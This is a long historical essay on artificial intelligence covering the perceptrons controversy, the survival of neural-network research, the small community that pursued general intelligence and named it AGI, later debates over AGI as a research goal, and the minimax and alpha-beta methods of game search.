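Olazaran interviewed 42 people for his thesis, nearly all of them in 1989. They included Minsky, Papert, Widrow, Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and Rosenblatt's sponsor at the Office of Naval Research, as well as leaders of the 1980s revival such as David Rumelhart and John Hopfield. Rosenblatt, the main figure on one side, had died in a boating accident in 1971. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who later became the best-known neural-network researchers, are not on the list of interviewees. Neural networks had just come back into fashion when the interviews took place, and the older interviewees were recalling quarrels from 20 or 30 years earlier.

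Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people took the proofs to mean that neural networks had no future and researchers should abandon them. In his view, this reading won because symbolic AI had become an established field with its own authorities and its own way of distributing money. Cardon and colleagues independently support the point about money, reporting that between 1964 and 1974 a small circle at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received 75% of what ARPA and the Air Force spent on AI research.

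Minsky's arguments against perceptrons were familiar long before the book, because he had been making them at conferences since the late 1950s. Rosen's group at SRI had built a neural-network machine called Minos, but switched to the robot Shakey in the mid-1960s. Rosen recalled that selling the robot to ARPA took a year and a half to two years, partly because some of the people he had to persuade "didn't like perceptrons" and knew that his group had worked on them.

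Minsky and Papert were open about wanting to affect funding. Minsky told Olazaran that neural-network researchers were trying to get money for bigger machines although their work didn't seem to be making progress. Papert (1988) admitted to "some hostility" behind the research in *Perceptrons* and thought connectionism had been wasting funds and effort. He wrote that people had read the book as proof that the approach was dead, when it had demonstrated much less.

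Another part of the official history is that Rosenblatt brought the reaction on himself by exaggerating. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected his machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In the demonstration behind the story, a simulated perceptron learned to distinguish squares on the left from squares on the right, and classified 97 out of 100 correctly. It could not have distinguished squares from triangles in varying positions, because it measured similarity by how much two shapes overlapped on the grid. Rosenblatt blamed the press, though he had written that perceptrons could have original ideas. But he was also frank with colleagues, and his 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems.

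Symbolic AI received similarly exaggerated publicity. A 1970 *Life* article about the robot Shakey attributed to Minsky a prediction of a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, but he denied having made it. Rosen thought the article contained a lot of rubbish but was glad of the attention. Exaggeration is therefore a poor explanation of why neural networks suffered so much more than symbolic AI.

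Olazaran is less convincing when he argues that one side's technical superiority can only be the result of a scientific controversy, not its cause. Nils Nilsson, who worked at SRI, says in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that neural networks fell out of favour mainly because nobody could work out how to train several layers. Olazaran's own chapters describe the same obstacle. It explains why researchers left in the 1960s, but MIT's authority and where the funding went better explain why few people tried again in the 1970s.

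People still repeat the official history. Only neural-network research nearly vanished after *Perceptrons*, but an essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) mentions the common view that the book brought on "a decade-and-a-half absence of AI research".

### What the citation counts show

Cardon and colleagues tried to measure how the standing of symbolic and connectionist work changed over time. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for two lists of terms. The symbolic list, which included "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Prolog", matched 65,522 publications. The connectionist list, which included "perceptron", "deep learning" and "Boltzmann machine", matched 106,278. They then compared how many publications each set cited from 1935 to 2005, adjusting for the size of the database. Symbolic work led from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s, and connectionist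 work was ahead again from the mid-1990s.

The connectionist return is surprisingly early, since neural networks became fashionable in computer science only around 2012. This is probably partly because Web of Science covers every discipline. A civil engineer's paper that used a small neural network to predict the strength of concrete would count as much as a paper on how networks learn. Neural networks could therefore be common in the scientific literature while AI departments and the main computer-vision conferences paid them little attention.

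The choice of search terms also affects the result. "Lisp", included to find papers on an AI programming language, must also have found some on the speech defect. A more serious problem is that neither list includes Bayesian networks or support vector machines, statistical methods that drew many researchers in the 1990s, so the result shows only two of several competing approaches. The searches also date from 2018, and deep-learning papers still cite the 1943 article in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron, so later success has probably raised the connectionist score for the early years.

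Cardon and colleagues also mapped the 100 most cited authors in 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence", linking authors cited in the same publication. An algorithm split the map into two communities, one containing Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, and the other containing Rumelhart, LeCun and Hinton. The second community also includes Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of support vector machines, and Leo Breiman, a statistician known for methods based on decision trees, so it looks more like machine learning in general than like neural networks.

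Citation counts date the fall of connectionism to the 1960s without relying on anyone's memory. However, they don't show whether a paper was cited with praise or dismissal, and they omit rejected papers and job candidates whom departments didn't hire.

### Two sentences in a textbook

Textbooks are evidence of what AI departments thought worth teaching. In Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published from 1971 to 1977. Their eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had done their PhDs under Minsky. Students at other universities therefore learned AI largely as it was understood at MIT and Stanford.

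In 1983 Elaine Rich, a recent PhD from Carnegie Mellon, published a textbook that became the main rival to Patrick Winston's. She wrote that people had made many attempts to build learning programs from a random network, but that "none of them have met with any degree of success," and that she would therefore not discuss the approach any further. An author could thus dismiss neural networks in two sentences, without giving an argument, and still have her book widely adopted, though this doesn't show how many AI researchers had examined the evidence.

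### Where the work survived

Three years later Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on back-propagation, a way of training hidden units. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth response, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The procedure runs an example forwards through the network and measures the error at the output. It then works backwards, giving each hidden unit a share of the blame in proportion to its influence. For hidden unit *j*, the share is

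*δ*ⱼ = *f*′(*a*ⱼ) × Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ*δ*ₖ

Here *a*ⱼ is the total input to the unit, *f*′(*a*ⱼ) is the slope of its response at that input, *w*ⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to a later unit *k*, and *δ*ₖ is the blame already worked out for *k*. The procedure then changes each weight coming into *j* by a small amount proportional to *δ*ⱼ and to the signal on that connection. After training on many examples, a network can often find hidden units like the two in the exclusive-or example on its own. Minsky and Papert's theorems remained true, but researchers now had a practical reason to doubt their judgement about networks with several layers.

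Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton had trained in both psychology and AI. Neural-network research had survived in psychology partly because many psychologists wanted a model of how people learn and remember, and programs written as explicit rules seemed to be poor models of this. Such researchers could publish in the field of cognitive science.

Physicists came to neural networks through an analogy with physics. Hopfield, at Caltech, treated a network with symmetrical connections like a physical system that settles into a low-energy state, with each stored memory as one of those states. Physicists already had mathematics for systems like that. Olazaran counts this analogy among the main things that brought new people into the field in the 1980s.

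Engineers had never depended on the approval of AI researchers. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that many people working on pattern recognition had regarded themselves since the 1950s as a separate research community, often in engineering schools. Manchester's neural-network specialists, for example, had backgrounds in electrical engineering and physics. The groups could also meet at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), so a researcher could have a career in neural networks without getting papers accepted at the main AI conference.

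Neural-network researchers also found support in Canada. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports long-running groups of researchers, made him a fellow. In 2004 it began funding a programme he led on neural computation and perception, whose members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. CIFAR's support mattered most in the 2000s, when neural networks were out of fashion again. But it can't fully explain why the approach survived, since the best-known practical success of neural networks had already come from AT&T, the American telephone company.

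### Rejected papers and scarce posts

Hinton has given audiences several examples of how reviewers treated neural-network research. By his account, NIPS rejected one of his deep-learning papers in 2007 because it had already accepted another on the subject. In 2009, a referee told Bengio that neural-network papers had no place at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2010, a computer-vision referee rejected a paper by LeCun even though its system beat the best existing results. The referee objected that the paper taught nothing about vision because the system had learned everything.

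Leading journals and conferences did publish research on neural networks, although individual referees may well have been as hostile as Hinton says. Outsiders can't read the referees' reports to check. *Science* published Hinton's work on deep networks in 2006. In 2009, ICML's programme included a paper by Bengio and colleagues on training neural networks with easy examples first, and the conference gave a prize to a Stanford paper on deep networks.

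LeCun's complaint about vision conferences has better support, because he also made it at the time. In 2012 he withdrew a paper from the main American vision conference after poor reviews, in a letter accusing the referees of being ignorant of his methods or hostile to them. ICML accepted the work the same year. One case doesn't show how often this happened, but it suggests that the reception depended heavily on the audience.

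There is less evidence about academic posts. Bengio has said that he had to talk students into working on neural networks because they worried about their careers. He, Hinton and LeCun all led university groups in the 2000s, so their careers are not evidence that posts were scarce. Younger researchers who gave up or changed subject are less likely to have told their stories, and counting them would require hiring records.

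### Success before 2012, and good rivals

Bell Labs began working on handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate ZIP code reading. It also designed special neural-network chips. LeCun was on the staff and Bengio was a postdoctoral researcher there, and by 1996 the cheque-machine maker NCR was selling their technology to banks. By then, Rich's earlier claim that such methods had met with no success was no longer true.

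Some AI departments had noticed neural networks. When Haigh and two fellow students interviewed the AI group at Manchester in 1994, its professor, David Brée, described AI as mostly "thrashing around" with perhaps three islands of success, of which neural networks were the most recent. Haigh was startled to reread this 30 years later, because by then he knew that neural networks were as old as AI. Two of the group's seven members worked on them. Neural networks had also returned to the curriculum as one method among many. Students who started a year after Haigh met them in the ordinary second-year courses, and one of the 27 chapters in Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook covered them.

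This was a reasonable amount of attention at the time. Support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, did about as well as neural networks on the data then available. When LeCun, Bengio and colleagues compared methods on a standard collection of handwritten digits in 1998, their best neural network misread 0.7% of the test digits and the best support vector machine misread 0.8%. By 2002 a support vector machine had reached 0.56%. Support vector machines were also easier to train, because training with given settings always finds the same best solution, while a neural network's result depends on its random starting weights. In speech recognition, statistical models of sounds and word sequences were good enough for consumer dictation software by the end of the 1990s.

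A referee who rejected a neural-network paper in 2000 might have been prejudiced, or might have been judging the method by its error rates. Neural networks needed far more data and computation before their advantage became obvious, and a researcher without either had good reason to use another method. Hinton and his colleagues turned out to be right about the approach, but that doesn't mean everyone who doubted them was unreasonable.

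### Whose exclusion?

The familiar account also credits only a few people. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group in Lugano, Switzerland, developed several kinds of neural network, has objected to this for years. When LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published a review of deep learning in *Nature* in 2015, he complained that they cited one another generously and neglected earlier work. His examples include Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who trained networks with several layers in Soviet Ukraine in 1965. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the efficient backward calculation behind back-propagation in 1970, though not for neural networks. Around 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan designed a layered image-recognition network that anticipated the structure of LeCun's digit reader.

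Schmidhuber has a personal stake, since a longer list of pioneers would include him, but the dates support his argument. The usual defence of Hinton, LeCun and Bengio is that they made these ideas work together and persuaded other people to use them, which is a different achievement from having them first. For example, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams didn't invent back-propagation, but their paper made it famous.

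In the 1960s, Ivakhnenko trained networks with several layers by fitting each layer to the data before adding the next and discarding the units that predicted badly. Nilsson's remark that nobody could train several layers is therefore too broad, though it was true of the American groups whose funding and reputations were at stake. Ivakhnenko's method was not a way to train Rosenblatt's all-or-nothing units, so it would not have answered Minsky and Papert directly.

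## The small group that pursued general intelligence

Neural-network researchers could answer their critics with error rates, but those who still wanted a machine with the full range of human abilities had no comparable results. From the mid-1970s, most of their colleagues stopped writing about that aim. Some of those who kept it had helped to found the field and held its highest honours, while others were young enthusiasts who knew each other mainly through internet mailing lists.

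### How the aim became embarrassing

Drew McDermott, who later warned of an "AI winter", wrote in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that AI was "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Writing for colleagues in the bulletin of the ACM's AI interest group, he scolded them for habits such as naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believing that it understood. He also noticed that they were defensive when outsiders called them cranks, but privately proud of exploring weird ideas, which he thought was the only way to make progress.

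McDermott was talking about AI as a whole. But researchers who feel that close to the border will probably drop the claims most likely to push them over it, and in the 1970s the obvious one to drop was that a machine could be as clever as a person. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of the field and tracked down many of the original predictions. He found that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the failure of earlier forecasts. The boom of the 1980s didn't revive the subject because it focused on expert systems for narrow commercial jobs.

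In 1991 Rodney Brooks complained that nobody talked about the full range of human intelligence any more. Researchers had retreated, he wrote, into specialised subproblems such as vision, language and ways of representing knowledge. The dreamers still in the field hoped that the pieces would one day fit together. Brooks doubted it, because researchers in each subfield made their problem manageable by assuming that some other part of the system had already done the hard work of perception. He proposed building complete but very simple robots that could get around a real room as an insect does, then gradually adding abilities, rather than attempting human-level intelligence directly.

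Much later, Brooks wrote that the goal of human-level intelligence had probably attracted most researchers to AI during its first sixty years. This is compatible with his earlier complaint, because a student could join the field for that goal and then write a thesis on checking plans for errors. The goal had lost its place in papers and grant proposals, but we can't tell from those how many people still privately believed in it.

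Researchers' attitudes to the Turing test changed in a similar way. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) draws on a history of the test by Robert French, who found that AI researchers had moved from asking how to pass it to asking why they couldn't. Cohen describes this as a shift from hubris to a gnawing worry that AI was on the wrong track.

### Nilsson's argument

Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the robot Shakey and later chaired Stanford's computer science department, thought the field had retreated too far from general systems. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) described a shift from programs meant to solve problems of every kind to "performance programs", which did one specialised job well. He dated the shift to the 1970s and said it happened partly because general systems were very hard to build. He wanted to keep specialised programs and build general systems, which he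 called "habile", that could learn to use them as tools, much as an accountant learns to use a spreadsheet.

He also claimed that AI was starting another transition, back towards general competence. He was still waiting for it thirteen years later, when he wrote *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), a set of slides for a Stanford class. The slides listed 22 technical tools that the field had produced, from hidden Markov models to neural networks. Nilsson noted that researchers were using these tools in biology, medicine and business but that few were working towards human-level AI, and he asked the class why. His last slide had a joke about progress, which he credited to Peter Hart, one of the inventors of A*. In the joke, AI was a 40-year-old diagnostician in 1970 and a 20-year-old hot-rod driver by 2005, and the date when it would become a ten-year-old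 human was marked with question marks.

Nilsson's answer was partly that his colleagues were protecting their reputations. In a passage that Nick Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence* (2014) and Ciro Santilli reproduces on his website, Nilsson says that concern for respectability had had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". He had heard them say that people used to criticise AI for its flossiness, and that now it had made solid progress, it shouldn't risk losing its respectability. He thought this had led to more work on "weak AI", meaning aids to human thought, and less on "strong AI", the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence. Caution would have this effect because a program that helps a doctor can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, while everyone will compare a program that is supposed to be intelligent with a person. According to Bostrom, Marvin Minsky, John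 McCarthy and Patrick Winston made similar complaints.

These were all senior men complaining about younger colleagues, so they may have underestimated how many of those colleagues found narrower problems more interesting. But Nilsson reports what he heard people say, and it closely resembles the defensiveness McDermott had described.

In a 2005 essay called "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", Nilsson tried to make the goal concrete by proposing an "employment test" to replace the Turing test. To pass it, programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably. Nilsson (2010) explains that he meant every kind of paid work, skilled and unskilled, manual and managerial. His 2008 slides took examples from an American list of more than 1,500 occupations, including computer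 programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor.

If machines could do 300 of 1,500 jobs, the score would be 20%. This improves on the Turing test, which a program either passes or fails, and it doesn't reward a program for fooling a judge. But the score depends heavily on how work is divided into jobs. If machines could do nine-tenths of the tasks in every occupation but not the rest, the score would be zero, even though most of the work could be automated. Conversely, engineers could raise the score by building 1,500 separate machines, none of them generally intelligent. To avoid this, Nilsson argued that researchers should build a system that people could teach, with enough built-in ability to learn whichever job it was given.

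He had set a smaller version of the same problem in 1996, which was to build a robot errand-runner for an ordinary office building. The robot would have to do anything the occupants could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, and work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Since the builders couldn't anticipate every request, it would need to learn some of its tasks on the job.

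### Why most researchers chose narrower problems

Researchers in 1990 had good reason to stay with narrow problems. Several leading researchers had promised general intelligence within a generation, and that generation had passed without it. The programs behind those promises solved carefully simplified problems but usually failed on larger ones. Grant applicants therefore had no good evidence that another attempt would go better.

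Narrow problems also let researchers measure their progress. From the late 1980s, American speech-recognition groups with defence funding tested their programs on the same recordings, and a government standards laboratory counted the words each program got wrong. A group could prove within a year that its method was better, and rival groups could copy it. Nobody could run such a contest for general intelligence, because researchers had no agreed, testable definition of it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence from different sciences.

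According to Nilsson, Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, rejected the goal of human-level AI. They argued that it was in some ways too modest, since programs could already outperform people in many areas. They also argued that AI had no need to imitate people, just as aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, and that "human cognition is not in short supply", because there are plenty of people and reproduction reliably produces more.

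Nilsson replied that employers would always want machines that were cheaper than workers, however many workers there were, and that scientists would keep building models of the brain to understand it. This shows that people will keep trying, but not that they should. Hayes and Ford's comparison with flight is also weaker than it looks, because engineers who ignored feathers still wanted to fly, and someone can ignore how the human mind works and still want a machine with its range of abilities.

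The best evidence for the mainstream's focus on narrow, measurable problems came in 2012, when AlexNet won a photograph-labelling contest. Nobody in 1995 could have known that would happen, and the narrow work did not resolve Nilsson's worry that nobody was working on how to combine the pieces.

### Who kept the aim

Researchers who were already famous could most easily keep general intelligence as their aim. McCarthy and Minsky had both won the Turing Award by 1971 and could say what they liked. Minsky told an audience in Boston in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". McCarthy also protected himself by avoiding a specific date. In 1977 he said that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs and might take anywhere from five to 500 years. He estimated that it would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. Nilsson was nearly as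 careful, writing only that human-level AI would probably arrive sometime this century.

Some researchers with ordinary university careers also worked on general systems, but under another name. In the early 1980s Allen Newell and two of his doctoral students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, began a program called SOAR. According to Nilsson, it treated every task as a search for a desired state. When SOAR could not determine its next step, it treated that choice as a new problem to solve first, and repeated this process at as many levels as necessary. It then stored the result as a rule, so that it wouldn't have to solve the same problem again. One version simulated fighter pilots in military training exercises. John Anderson's ACT-R, another general system, was mainly a theory of human thinking, and psychologists used it to predict, for example, how dialling a mobile phone affects driving.

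SOAR's developers wanted it to handle the full range of tasks expected of an intelligent agent, and they and others published several hundred articles about it. This work makes it hard to argue that general intelligence had disappeared from universities, although the researchers called their subject "cognitive architecture". Researchers in that field could also publish a model as good psychology if it matched human reaction times, even when it was nowhere near human-level intelligence.

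Some theorists approached the problem mathematically. Ray Solomonoff, who had been at the Dartmouth meeting, published a general theory of prediction in the early 1960s. He considered every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far and gave shorter programs more weight. The theory can't be run on a real computer, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever finish. Hutter, who worked at Jürgen Schmidhuber's institute in Lugano from 2000, combined Solomonoff's theory with decision theory to describe an ideal agent called AIXI. Schmidhuber's own theoretical design was a machine that rewrites its program whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement.

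The third circle formed around Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran an AI company in New York during the dot-com boom. Legg and Pei Wang both worked for him there. Wang designed a reasoning system to cope with too little knowledge and time. Legg later did his doctorate with Hutter in Lugano, which connected the enthusiasts with the theorists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no degree, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He came to believe that a machine more intelligent than people would be extremely dangerous unless its builders first worked out how to give it the right goals.

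### Intelligence as a formula

In 2007 Legg and Hutter published a definition that answered the objection about vagueness, at least on paper. In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and rewards, such as a maze with a prize in it or a game of chess. Their formula gives each agent *π* a score:

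*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

*E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *μ* on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

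For example, imagine that only three environments exist. A specialist does perfectly in the most complicated one and badly in the others, while a generalist does fairly well in all three:

| Length of shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Multiplying each reward by its weight and adding the results gives the specialist about 0.020 and the generalist about 0.113. A chess program would score low on such a measure for the same reason, however well it played.

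The formula doesn't refer to people, so it could in principle rank a machine far above them. Hutter's AIXI is defined so that it gets the highest possible score. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. The ranking also depends on the reference computer, since a program that is short on one may be long on another. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that, for any agent a computer can run, one can choose a reference computer that gives it a score as close as one likes to the maximum. The formula also ignores how much computation an agent uses, which is most of the difficulty in practice.

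With this definition, critics could no longer say that general intelligence had no precise meaning, but they could still say that no laboratory could measure it. AGI researchers kept practical tests alongside the formula. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, lists several. One requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and was inspired by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's remark that no robot ever would. Goertzel's requires a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree in the same way as human students. MIRI thought Nilsson's employment test was harder still, and the Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* treats making coffee as a special case of the employment test.

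### From "Real AI" to AGI

The name came from the search for a book title. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. According to Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the provisional title was "Real AI", but he knew this was too controversial, presumably because it implied that everyone else's AI wasn't real. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he preferred it to the alternatives. He remembers the book coming out in 2005, though Springer's edition is dated 2007.

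The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same thing, but Goertzel saw two drawbacks in that term. It implied that specialised systems were weak, which seemed insulting to the people who had built good ones, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers also used it in John Searle's sense, for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" avoided both problems and recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that no real system would be completely general and that nobody had a fully clear idea of what intelligence was.

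Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers. Gubrud was thinking mainly about war, and he meant systems that could match or exceed the human brain and replace people in nearly any industrial or military operation. His use of the phrase didn't catch on.

The new name, AGI, let supporters of the old aim find each other without first arguing that the rest of the field had gone wrong. Goertzel organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and the first full AGI conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008. The conferences became annual, and researchers polled participants about timelines at two of them. They also attracted people from outside Goertzel's circle who worked on cognitive architectures. Some of these researchers drew up a roadmap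 for the subject and took their overall goal from Nilsson's 2005 essay.

### How far out was the fringe?

Legg told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe". He said that he and his colleagues still met a lot of eye-rolling at conferences in 2010. By the time of the interview he was chief scientist at one of the world's most successful AI laboratories, and that success may have led him to exaggerate the earlier dismissal. Goertzel's account of the book title is consistent with Legg's, but it is also a recollection, and Goertzel is a friend of Legg's.

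Statements from the time partly support him. In 2009 a panel of leading researchers convened by the American AI association reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly design ever more intelligent machines. Nilsson wrote in 2010 that the idea of a coming singularity had "provoked much derision", and he called some of Kurzweil's predictions rather outlandish. The title of Nilsson's 2005 essay suggests he expected readers to laugh.

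But that essay appeared in the anniversary issue of the same association's *AI Magazine*, which in 2006 gave a special issue to research on human-level intelligence. In 2010 Nilsson thought that human-level AI was still the goal of many researchers. Legg himself earned a doctorate on the subject and then took a research post at University College London. Colleagues were most likely reacting less to the aim than to the predictions that came with it. A respected professor could call human-level AI a distant goal without much risk, but a young researcher who expected it within a few decades, and thought it might kill everyone, was asking colleagues to accept much stronger claims.

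### The aim becomes company policy

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, and the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. That summer Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, an annual event run by Yudkowsky's institute. Peter Thiel, a major donor to the institute, became one of DeepMind's first investors. The company's stated aim was to "solve intelligence". Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, two years before its Go program, AlphaGo, made the company famous.

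OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015, and backers including Elon Musk pledged $1 billion. Its founders included Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, so a leading figure in mainstream deep learning was now openly associated with the pursuit of general intelligence. The founding announcement referred to "human-level AI", and OpenAI's 2018 charter made AGI its formal mission. By 2022 DeepMind was also using the term AGI to describe its long-term aim.

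In 2005, a young researcher who wanted to work on general intelligence needed a tolerant supervisor, but by 2016 it was the stated purpose of two well-funded employers. Their funding and hiring don't show that academics had come to accept their arguments, because investors can fund an aim that most professors reject, and researchers can join a company for its computers and salaries without believing in its mission.

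### Is AGI a proper scientific aim?

Now that companies and governments treat AGI as a serious goal, critics mostly argue about whether it is a good one. *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 paper with more than a dozen authors, identified six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile goals. Hendrix (2025) interviewed three of the paper's authors, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Margaret Mitchell and Eryk Salvaggio, in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*

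The first trap is an illusion of consensus. People who say "AGI" seem to agree with each other, but they may want different things, and they don't argue about it because they use the same word. Mitchell had worked on technology to assist disabled people, where the goal is to help a particular person do something. She thinks talk of AGI sidelines such work. Another trap is bad science. If a laboratory never states exactly what it is trying to build, no experiment can show that it has failed. Salvaggio pointed out that when a new model works, people take this as support for whatever theory they had about why it would work. A scientist would ask whether it works for the reasons predicted.

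The paper asked researchers to set more specific goals, to pursue several kinds of goal at once, and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. Three of its arguments come from *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), which argues that every definition of AGI contains a judgement about what is valuable. OpenAI's definition and Nilsson's employment test both count economically valuable work, and Nilsson's test gives no credit for looking after one's own children. Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels leaves out physical tasks, although a test such as making coffee is no harder to apply than many mental ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object when researchers present such choices as purely technical, though they don't regard the choices themselves as mistakes.

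The case is weakest where it links bad science to AGI in particular. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every scientific problem the paper describes also exists without AGI, though he thinks AGI makes them worse. If he is right, better experiments might help more than dropping the goal. He was also surprised by how thoughtful many accounts of AGI were. A defender of the goal can add that a vague aim sometimes produces precise work, such as Legg and Hutter's formula, and that medicine manages with the word "health", which is also value-laden and lacks a sharp definition.

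Other researchers have tried to define AGI more precisely. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined it as matching the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. They divided this into ten areas from the psychology of human intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and weighted them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. This meets the demand for a definite target but doesn't answer the objection about values, because someone still had to decide that the ten areas should count equally.

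Many academics seem to share the critics' priorities. When the American AI association surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of AI research, 77% preferred to aim for systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. Respondents had to choose one aim, though many might want both, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of them regard AGI as an unscientific aim.

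In February 2026 four academics at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They argued that this doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, or a mind that works like ours, since no individual human is good at everything. Their evidence included an experiment in which people had short text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

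Critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus deny that current systems qualify, because these systems can still fail unpredictably on problems unlike those they have learned from. Chen and colleagues can reply that people make strange mistakes too, so both sides need a standard for how much unreliability is too much. The answer depends just as much on which tasks the definition includes. Chen and colleagues consider only cognitive tasks and don't require a body. Machines have not reached human level by Nilsson's test, because his list of jobs includes washing dishes and helping roofers, and no machine can yet take over either job in an ordinary restaurant or on an ordinary roof.

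## What success at chess and Go changed

Many of the first AI researchers saw chess as a good test of intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who wrote in 1983 that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected to find "the core of human intellectual behavior" in great chess playing. These researchers thought that a few principles lay behind everything intelligent people do, and that chess was as good a place as any to isolate them. In 1957, Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

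Chess had practical attractions too. Its rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and a program can play without seeing or moving physical pieces. Games against rated human players also give a clear measure of progress. Looking back, Feigenbaum and McCorduck mention an objection the researchers missed, that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

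### How a program searches a game

Alan Turing and Claude Shannon independently worked out the basic method for computer chess around 1950. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) describes it as a cycle of looking ahead, evaluating and "minimaxing". The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. It can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops after a set number of moves and scores each position it has reached. A simple scoring rule counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtracts Black's total from White's. The program then passes the scores back to the current position, assuming that White will always choose the highest score available and Black the lowest.

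Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to scores of +2 and +4, and the replies to B lead to −3 and +9. Black would choose the reply with the lower score in each case, so A is worth +2 and B is worth −3. White should play A, even though only B can lead to +9.

The program can also prune, or skip, part of this tree. Once it has calculated that A is worth +2 and that one reply to B gives −3, it doesn't need to evaluate the other reply. Black can already limit B to −3 or less, so B can't be better than A. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, reduces computation without making the program choose a worse move.

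A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average. Looking four moves ahead, two by each side, therefore gives 35⁴ = 1,500,625 positions. Pruning saves most when the program happens to try the best move first at every point. With *b* choices at each move and an even number of moves *d*, it then has to score only

2 × *b*^(*d*/2) − 1

positions. For chess four moves deep, that is 2 × 35² − 1 = 2,449. Real programs can't know the best moves in advance, so they save less than this.

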